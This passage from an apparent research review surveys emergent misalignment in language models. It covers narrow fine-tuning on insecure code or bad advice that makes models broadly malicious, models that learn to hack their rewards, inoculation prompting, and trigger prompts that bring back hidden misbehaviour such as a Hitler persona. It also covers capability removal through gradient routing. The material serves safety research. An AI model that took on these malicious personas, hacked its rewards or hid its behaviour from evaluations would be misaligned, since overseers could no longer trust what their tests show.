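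On this account, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes a malicious one more likely. Suppose a model writes as a malicious character with probability *m* = 0.01 and as an ordinary assistant otherwise. The malicious character writes insecure code 80% of the time and the assistant 2% of the time. The probability of insecure code is then

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0278

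Training on insecure code raises the logarithm of this probability. The logarithm's derivative with respect to *m* is (0.8 − 0.02) / 0.0278, or about 28, so training increases *m*, which affects answers on every subject. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, and the ordinary assistant also supplies it 80% of the time, the derivative is zero and *m* does not change, which matches the educational control.

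Reinforcement learning on narrow tasks can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers in a few narrow subjects. The resulting models became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the model already contained.

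The change was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of steps on good health advice, a subject unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

Several features contribute to the change in behaviour, in proportions that depend on the training data, so attributing it to a single "persona" is a simplification. Models trained on insecure code more often spoke of wanting control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

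### What a very small adapter can change

Wang and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that still causes emergent misalignment. They trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code, and found the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Misaligned answers reached 40% in models with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of answers remained coherent. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to produce the effect.

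Such an adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction to a layer's output, depending on the input. It can store very little new knowledge, so the harmful answers must come mainly from what the frozen model already contained.

These experiments therefore measure the spread of a disposition rather than a skill. GPT-4o could already describe a fraud or write a villain's lines before fine-tuning, and the training changed how often it did so unprompted. None of the eight questions tests whether the model gained a new ability. By contrast, Spanish could leak into an English-only configuration only if its vocabulary and grammar passed through the shared weights.

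A developer who wants to limit virology skills to vetted users can't estimate the risk of leakage from misalignment rates, because a disposition may spread where a skill would not. The trigger results also don't show that a skill would stay hidden, because password locks look just as secure in ordinary use and are usually easy to undo.

### Why the general solution wins

The insecure-code data only required malice in response to coding requests. Evans suggests that models become malicious in general because every training example favours malice. Saxena's results show that this explanation is incomplete. Saxena's models also saw no good behaviour in training, yet a phrase common to every training prompt was enough to confine the misalignment. The one-step formula for leakage partly explains this, since a training step has its largest effect on inputs that resemble the training example, but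 it does not explain why the boundary is so sharp.

Another possibility is that the general solution is easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues concluded this in 2026 using measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They hoped to find a run that had learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. The differences between runs shrank as they added test questions. In most of their experiments, across several models and subjects, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

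All these runs used LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt found a narrower solution by updating all the weights instead. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure code both ways. With a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned. With all the weights updated, 0.3% were, and the model's internal states moved slightly away from the misaligned persona's direction instead of toward it.

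Their explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding in detail, so making the whole model more malicious is an efficient way to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit. In the numerical example above, it can raise the ordinary assistant's 2% directly without changing *m*.

The capacity of full fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment when the harm was more obvious, as full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made more than 20% of answers misaligned. The code result is also a weak basis for a general rule because it comes from one family of models and the two methods used different learning rates. The result still matters to anyone who relies on adapters to keep configurations separate. Freezing the base model protects the configuration without the adapter, but training an adapter may encourage a narrow behaviour to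 spread within the configuration that uses it.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the persona direction causes misalignment. They extracted it from one model and added it to the internal states of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions. Removing a misaligned model's own direction cut its rate from 21% to 10%. But when they steered a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, and it rose with all three random seeds. The direction contributes to the behaviour, but training can evidently produce it in other ways.

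### Incoherence, judges and damaged models

Small rates like these depend heavily on the scoring. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet-themed material. Rates of this size can arise without any malicious training data, so matched controls such as the secure-code model are essential.

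*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures misalignment without a judge at the scoring stage. It takes pairs of fixed answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measures how fine-tuning shifts their relative probability. Separate models trained on medical, financial and sports advice all moved toward the misaligned answer in nine of ten validation pairs. The medical model had written all these answers, so the other two had shifted toward the same kind of response. In ordinary tests, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8% to 34.5% of the time, well above the rates that Gupta and colleagues got from harmless data.

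A further objection is that fine-tuning may simply damage a model. Domingues and colleagues built a test called EMERGE to separate a change of disposition from a loss of ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the training subject. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

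where r is the rate of the behaviour. If deception rises from 50% to 60%, for instance, Δ is 0.2, because the model has used up a fifth of the room it had to get worse. Mathematics, science questions and instruction-following served as a separate check on ability.

In six of the eight models, average ability changed by less than two percentage points, while Δ averaged as much as 0.31. Lost ability therefore can't explain much of Δ in those models, though it may explain part of the highest score, 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, which lost 6.7 points. Controls trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no rise in bad behaviour. However, coherence fell by as much as 27 points in Qwen3-8B. EMERGE scores only coherent answers, so its results for that model may come from an unrepresentative sample.

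Narrow fine-tuning may cause broad misalignment partly by undoing earlier safety training and exposing the pretrained model underneath, but that can't be the whole cause. Two findings fit this explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, and Zhang and colleagues found a modest correlation, about 0.3 on their larger question sets, between the pretrained and misaligned models' scores on each question. But OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned, and so did base models, which have had no safety training.

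### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, giving each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete. They compared every model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but among the open models only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 did so with both random seeds. Three more did so with one seed.

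Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the affected models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early would usually have avoided it. Evans had reported that insecure-code and secure-code models diverge very early in training. The two findings may be compatible, because Evans tracked the probability of misaligned answers directly, while Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference. Their test could miss a small early shift. Similarly, the toxic persona feature rose before any misaligned answers appeared. Stopping early may therefore leave some of the change in place.

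The apparent size threshold, above 200 billion parameters, seems specific to the insecure-code data. Turner and colleagues got strong effects by fine-tuning far smaller models on bad advice, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and misalignment in models from 4 to 70 billion parameters. In those same models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but raised discrimination by 0.18 on EMERGE's scale.

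One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, with an average Δ of 0.001 across the 13 datasets, although its adapters had trained normally. Most of its 64 layers use a different mechanism in place of ordinary attention, and the adapters did not modify that mechanism in 48 of them. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may have limited what the adapters could do. If so, the result reflects where they placed the adapters rather than the model being resistant to change. Fine-tuning all its weights on the same data would test this.

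## Tying a behaviour to a training context, 2025 to 2026

Models that learned to write insecure code for users who had asked for it mostly stayed aligned elsewhere. In October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently proposed inoculation prompting, a general training method that relies on the same effect, in two papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Both teams start with training data that teach something useful along with something unwanted. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, leave the answers unchanged, and fine-tune the model as usual. They drop the instruction when the model goes into use.

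Tan and colleagues first tried tying a behaviour to a training context using mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

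The researchers then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the examples in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The datasets contained insecure code, *reward hacking* (earning a reward through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task), and odd but harmless tastes in art and music, respectively. The prompt removed most of the broad misalignment in all three cases. But the models kept the narrow habits and still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

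Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. Adding an instruction to the training prompts that asked for such programs made the model hard-code answers less often afterwards. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, probably because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow a request from the hard-coded programs. The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

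### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent it

Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions differ from the training data. Tan and colleagues argue that if the prompt already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, the model has little left to learn, so there is less pressure to change how it behaves in general.

The toy model of a password lock also shows how this could work. The probability of the behaviour is again σ(a + s·p), but p now marks whether the instruction is in the prompt, and training can change both the default a and the instruction's effect s. Suppose a starts at −4.6, which gives a probability of 1%, and the behaviour appears in 99% of the training examples, so a + s·p must reach +4.6 to match. If the instruction is in every training example, a and s have the same gradient, so each rises by 4.6, half the required increase.

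| Instruction during training | Behaviour with the instruction, before training | Behaviour without the instruction, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 1% | 50% |
| Weak request | 50% | 9% |
| Strong request | 98% | 1.3% |

Wichers and colleagues found the pattern shown in the last three rows. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out a behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. The two correlated at 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral (another open model), 0.57 for agreeing with wrong answers, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for the misleading clue. The pattern did not hold in Qwen2-7B, which had no prior training in following instructions. No instruction made it hack before training, yet some still inoculated it well, which the toy model can't explain.

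The meaning of the instruction also matters. Tan and colleagues found that neither a meaningless tag nor a placebo worded much like an effective prompt prevented emergent misalignment. But a model can learn what a prompt means beforehand. After they taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. A similar prompt about Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, was less effective.

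*Inoculation prompting* originally theorised that the instruction turned hacking into obedience, so the model would stay obedient. In an online discussion of the paper, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project revised this explanation, saying that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a reward-hacking persona. This is consistent with the toy model, in which an instruction that pushed the probability above 99% would lower a.

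Inoculation prompting can be sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Reducing false agreement also does not teach a model to correct mistakes. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's mistake on a rebuilt version of the same mathematics test.

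### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both teams fine-tuned on fixed sets of answers. The best-known result from reinforcement learning is by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models that had learned to hack rewards in the company's production training environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, prompts that presented hacking as acceptable reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

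Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model once with each of six prompts, which ranged from asking it to hack to forbidding hacking. The model learned to hack under all six, and the prompts' effect on misalignment was less clear than in Anthropic's study. This is weak evidence against the method, because a comparable run scored only 4.3% on their combined measure of misalignment, which left little for a prompt to reduce.

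### Mixing bad data with good

These studies mostly tested whether a behaviour had disappeared from ordinary use. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues asked whether it would come back when a prompt resembled the training data. They call misalignment that appears only under such prompts *conditional misalignment*, and they looked for it after three common remedies.

The first remedy was to dilute the harmful training data with benign data. In one set of recipes, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions about wishes, boredom and money. When the questions were given a maritime theme, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% for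 a question about historical guests at a seafood dinner. These are three selected questions with 100 sampled answers each, so the smallest figure means little by itself. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so a general loss of ability does not explain the change.

In a second experiment, they mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They tested the models with and without a *system prompt* (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the models to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

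| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code in training | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Code-like system prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code-like system prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of bad data in GPT-4o's fine-tuning set from 90% to 20% barely lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the code-like prompt. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. On some questions, the fine-tuned model's rate peaked at an intermediate share of bad data.

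The toy model suggests why standard tests looked almost clean. Benign chat has no code in the prompt, so it keeps *a* low, while the insecure examples can still raise *s*, the effect of a coding context. The models with deliberate triggers in the previous section learned from a similar contrast, but here nobody had meant to create a trigger.

The second remedy, benign training after the bad data, left much less misalignment. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat reduced misalignment to nearly zero in the standard test and to 0.41%, about ten times as high, under the code-like prompt. Two of the eight questions accounted for most of the misalignment under the code-like prompt.

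Later training may protect mainly in the situations it covers. Dubiński and colleagues describe a larger failure of this kind from Anthropic's study. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Prompts that bring an inoculated behaviour back

The third remedy was inoculation. Tan and colleagues had already been surprised to find that the prompt "You write secure code" could restore misalignment in a model inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. When their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, appeared at a conference in 2026, the wording of its subtitle had changed from "can suppress them" to "can reduce trait expression".

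Dubiński and colleagues inoculated eight copies of GPT-4.1 in the same way and tried a range of system prompts. Misalignment reached 31%. It returned even with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and was especially high with a prompt that encouraged politically incorrect answers. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a model trained on secure code reacted this way to these harmless prompts.

One experiment tied a hidden persona to an unusual answer format. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the unusual format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained on the data called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training prevented this in nine of ten runs, as long as the instruction was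 absent afterwards.

Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so only in some runs, with rates from 0% to 90%. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when prompts were very close to the original wording. Broader misalignment changed less than the persona did. It was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the instruction was restored.

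Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested, and they suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for reasons why Anthropic's results were better. Anthropic's models had learned from their own outputs, which is called *on-policy* training. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for such answers. With the system prompt restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's responses to the standard questions were misaligned when it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. On-policy training also stopped harmless and opposite prompts from triggering misalignment in GPT-4.1. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not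 Qwen3-32B.

Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before they answered. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B.

| Training answers | Misaligned with the inoculation prompt restored |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| Written with reasoning, which stayed in the data | 3.1% |

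They suggest that the reasoning acts as further inoculation, because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. This can account for only the last 3.2 points of the drop, since the first 12.1 points came from data with empty reasoning tags. Either the tags or differences in the answers must have mattered more.

### Internal states as a guide to triggers

A developer can't test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are likely to bring a behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict this from the model's internal states. They inoculated two sizes of Qwen2.5 against misalignment from five datasets of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored.

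For every system prompt, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer. They then computed the cosine similarity between this state and the average state from the inoculated training examples. They also used a separate language model to measure how similar the prompts were as text.

| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation with internal similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
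|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity may fail for capitals because a prompt that forbids them is worded much like one that requires them. The results also fit the one-step formula for leakage, in which one example affects another more when their final internal states are similar. In the toy model, p would then be a matter of degree, and internal similarity would be one way to estimate it.

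The evidence is only correlational. Some test prompts openly asked for bad advice, so part of the correlation may reflect how directly a prompt requests the behaviour. Moving the internal state toward the training average without changing the prompt would be a stronger test of whether similarity to that average causes the behaviour to return.

### Making a model consistent across prompts

*Consistency training* aims to remove the difference between a model's behaviour in two contexts. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, write the general objective as

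L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two contexts for it, f is the output or internal state that should match in both, and d measures the difference. For conditional misalignment, inoculated models' answers were recorded without a system prompt, and the models were then fine-tuned to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt restored.

In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment fell almost to zero with the prompt restored and stayed near zero without it. It also fell under paraphrased and less direct prompts. But the method starts from a known trigger, and the tests used only five answers to each of eight questions. The method also copies the model's default behaviour, so it could spread misalignment if that behaviour were already bad.

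Consistency training is useful against behaviour that nobody wants in any configuration. It would not help a developer who wants to keep a skill in only one configuration, because it makes the two configurations behave alike.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, try to sharpen the boundary instead. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. It pairs these with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted behaviour and adds the inoculation prompt only to the remaining examples. In the toy model, the clean examples keep *a* low, so the instruction's effect, *s*, has to account for nearly everything learned from the bad examples.

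In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run. Across six pairs of behaviours, such as writing in French and writing in capitals, less of the unwanted behaviour leaked into other prompts than with ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. The gain remained when ordinary inoculation used the same clean examples equally often, so the choice of prompts had its own effect. Putting bad answers into the clean set increased leakage substantially, whereas needlessly inoculating good answers did little harm, so inoculation is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

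Asking for the unwanted behaviour still produced it. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened the behaviour roughly in proportion. The researchers also tied the behaviour to a password, so that the instruction or the password alone had much less effect than both together. This resembles a password lock on a skill, but the researchers did not search systematically for prompts that might bypass it.

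*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing self-report examples into inoculated training reduced the spread of misalignment to related prompts in GPT-4.1.

### An invented token as the boundary

Ordinary words separate contexts poorly because they also occur in harmless prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a new token instead. A developer can choose its meaning and stop the model from producing it. Meaningless tags do not inoculate, and a new token starts without a meaning, so the team taught the model the token's meaning during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

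Researchers trained Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by a new token, and behave normally elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every system prompt. They tested it without the token on similar advice questions and six broader tests of misalignment.

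| Model and system prompt in the test | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The prompts in the last three rows use ordinary English words instead of the new token. Yet "quarantine mode" brought risky advice back to about the level of the model without midtraining. The documents had given the token a meaning close enough to that of existing words that those words also worked as triggers.

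Models trained with standard inoculation prompting gave less risky advice than those with the token and showed about the same broader misalignment, so the token offered no clear advantage here. The token did better in one reinforcement-learning experiment, where the model with the broadest set of documents stayed near zero in every run, while inoculation prompting failed at least once. In another experiment, the models also had to follow detailed formatting rules. When similar rules appeared in the test questions, misalignment rose in the models with the token but hardly changed in those with inoculation prompting.

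The method was also hard to tune. It did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters, gave mixed results at 550 billion, and worked less well with 1.8 billion tokens of documents than with 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with too many documents, the examples of misbehaviour influence the model more than the statement that misbehaviour belongs only in quarantine.

### Contained or only hidden

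One reading of these results is that the training limits the behaviour, either because the model learns less of it overall or because the model ties it to a narrow context. If so, most prompts will be safe, the remaining triggers will be easy to recognize, and even the original training prompt will bring back less misbehaviour than ordinary fine-tuning would have caused.

The other reading is that the model has learned the behaviour about as well as it would have otherwise, and standard tests miss the contexts where it appears. If so, a wider search should keep finding triggers, including harmless-looking ones, and the behaviour should return at full strength.

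*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives some of the best evidence for containment. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of the protection remained when the test included the inoculation prompt, which would not happen if the behaviour had only become conditional on the prompt. In GPT-4.1, the harmless and opposite prompts no longer acted as triggers after on-policy training, which also supports containment.

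The Hitler persona fits the second reading better because it returned more strongly than in models without inoculation, and its triggers included an instruction with the opposite meaning. The results with diluted insecure code also support this reading, since GPT-4o's rate under the code-like prompt hardly depended on how much benign data it had been trained on.

Some of the apparent protection may not come from the inoculation prompt's content. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt during training, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so wanted traits also fade when the prompt is removed. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt restored the wanted traits but also brought back more of the unwanted ones. The toy model's second row shows the same effect, with an irrelevant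 instruction halving the default rate. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, prompts that asked for the bad behaviour reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

Whether an unwanted behaviour is mostly hidden or mostly prevented seems to depend on the training. After dilution or inoculation with another model's answers, a trigger can often still elicit much of the behaviour, while on-policy training can reduce how much of it the model learns. Both reduce misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, so passing a standard test is poor evidence that the behaviour is gone.

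A relearning test would better distinguish the two readings. A developer could fine-tune an inoculated model and the original model on the same few bad examples, without the inoculation prompt, and ask both about unrelated subjects. If the behaviour is only hidden, the inoculated model should become misaligned much sooner than the original, as password-locked models recover a skill after a few demonstrations. If the inoculated model learned little of the behaviour, the two should change at about the same pace.

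## Training a capability into removable parameters, 2024 to 2026

Inoculation and password locks leave a behaviour in weights that every configuration uses, so a prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring it back. A developer who controls pretraining can instead decide in advance which part of the network will store a capability, train it there, and delete that part from the copies meant for ordinary users.

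### One expert for each kind of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward layer of a language model with eight alternatives, called *experts*. Each expert processed only the training documents labeled as one kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. The model used the same attention layers and embeddings for all eight kinds.

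Switching off an expert should leave a model that behaves as if it had never read the kind of text that expert was trained on. Gururangan and colleagues checked this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so higher is worse. In their smallest model, perplexity averaged 18.2 with all the experts available and 28.5 on text whose expert was missing. A model retrained without that text averaged 30.6. Removing the expert therefore raised perplexity about 83% as much as never training on the text.

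The remaining gap may come from the shared layers, which were trained on all eight kinds of text. Gururangan and colleagues warn that because of these layers, removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's subject. Their comparison also measures only behaviour, and RMU passed behavioural tests while leaving most of the knowledge in the weights.

### Routing gradients to chosen weights

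In DEMix, a document's label determines which part of the network runs. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used labels to control which part learns. The whole network runs on every example, but a mask blocks the gradient from some parts. If *h* is the output of a layer, they replace it with

m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. With m = 1 the layer trains normally. With m = 0 it computes the same output and learns nothing from that example.

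Their main test used a 28-million-parameter model and simple children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. Before training, they added neurons to some layers. During training, they let selected tokens in the forget stories update mainly those neurons. They then deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the rest of the network on other stories to repair the damage.

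Filtering resisted relearning best when every forget story had a label. Retraining on 64 forget stories undid most of RMU's effect, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. DEMix failed when any labels were missing, because its general expert learned about forests from the unlabelled stories. However, the more data Cloud and colleagues routed in gradient routing, the worse the model performed on the stories it was supposed to retain.

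They also tried the method on a 700-million-parameter model, routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text and 1.69 on papers about dangerous biology. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two of the biology papers. The loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But the remaining difference is small, and retraining on only two papers is a weak attack.

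### Absorption

In these experiments, labelling part of a subject also moved unlabelled parts of it into the removable neurons. For example, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the internal state of a 300-million-parameter model, and that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

This effect is called *absorption*. Training on labelled examples builds useful features in the removable part of the network. That part also runs on unlabelled examples, where those features already help with prediction. This makes the prediction error smaller, so the rest of the network has less to learn.

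Suppose the correct output on forget text is 1 and the network's output is w + a, where w is a shared weight and a is a removable one. Both start at zero. Labelled examples update only a, while unlabelled examples update both. If one example in five is unlabelled, a takes five small steps for every step w takes. When the output reaches 1, a is 5/6 and w is 1/6, so deleting a leaves an output of 1/6. Filtering removes the labelled examples, and the unlabelled ones that remain eventually train w to 1. In DEMix, w also reaches 1, because a does not run on unlabelled examples and can't reduce their error.

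The removable part may not need protection from stray gradients. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles without blocking any gradients. Each layer had 500 neurons that ran on every article and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article used a fixed random set of 100 neurons from the pool, so two articles had only about one pool neuron per layer in common.

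Facts that occurred in a single article were stored in the neurons assigned to that article. Ghosal and colleagues explain that the shared neurons receive conflicting updates from all the other articles, so the article's own neurons learn the fact first and leave little for the shared ones to learn. When the researchers used the neurons of the most similar article instead, the model lost most facts specific to the original article but kept facts that several articles had in common. It did about as well as a model retrained without the article.

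### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), a stricter form of gradient routing. SGTM reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the forget set. These are the *forget parameters*, and the others are the *retain parameters*.

| Training text | Parameters it uses | Parameters it updates |
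|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Forget parameters only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as retain | Retain parameters only | Retain parameters only |

After training, the developer sets all the forget parameters to zero. To prepare the model for this, the developer switches those parameters off while training it on text labelled as retain. Only a small share of the harmless text needs this label, and the rest can be left unlabelled.

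Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, which also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for the retain parameters before the optimizer step. It also covers layers that forget text could still update in the earlier version. When Shilov and colleagues tested the earlier version on Wikipedia, its final losses matched those of a filtered model about 20% of the way through training.

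### Leakage counted in tokens

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses part of the forget set.

To measure how much Spanish reached the retain parameters, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This showed how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss on Spanish text. They then defined

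leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the removable parameters were deleted, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token the classifier misses goes into ordinary training.

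The metric is easy to interpret, but it may make SGTM look more effective than it is. Deleting parameters can push Spanish words to extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if a trivial adjustment to the output would reverse the effect. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by training one offset per token, but not when they measured leakage. The separation was also incomplete because the Spanish text updated the shared embeddings.

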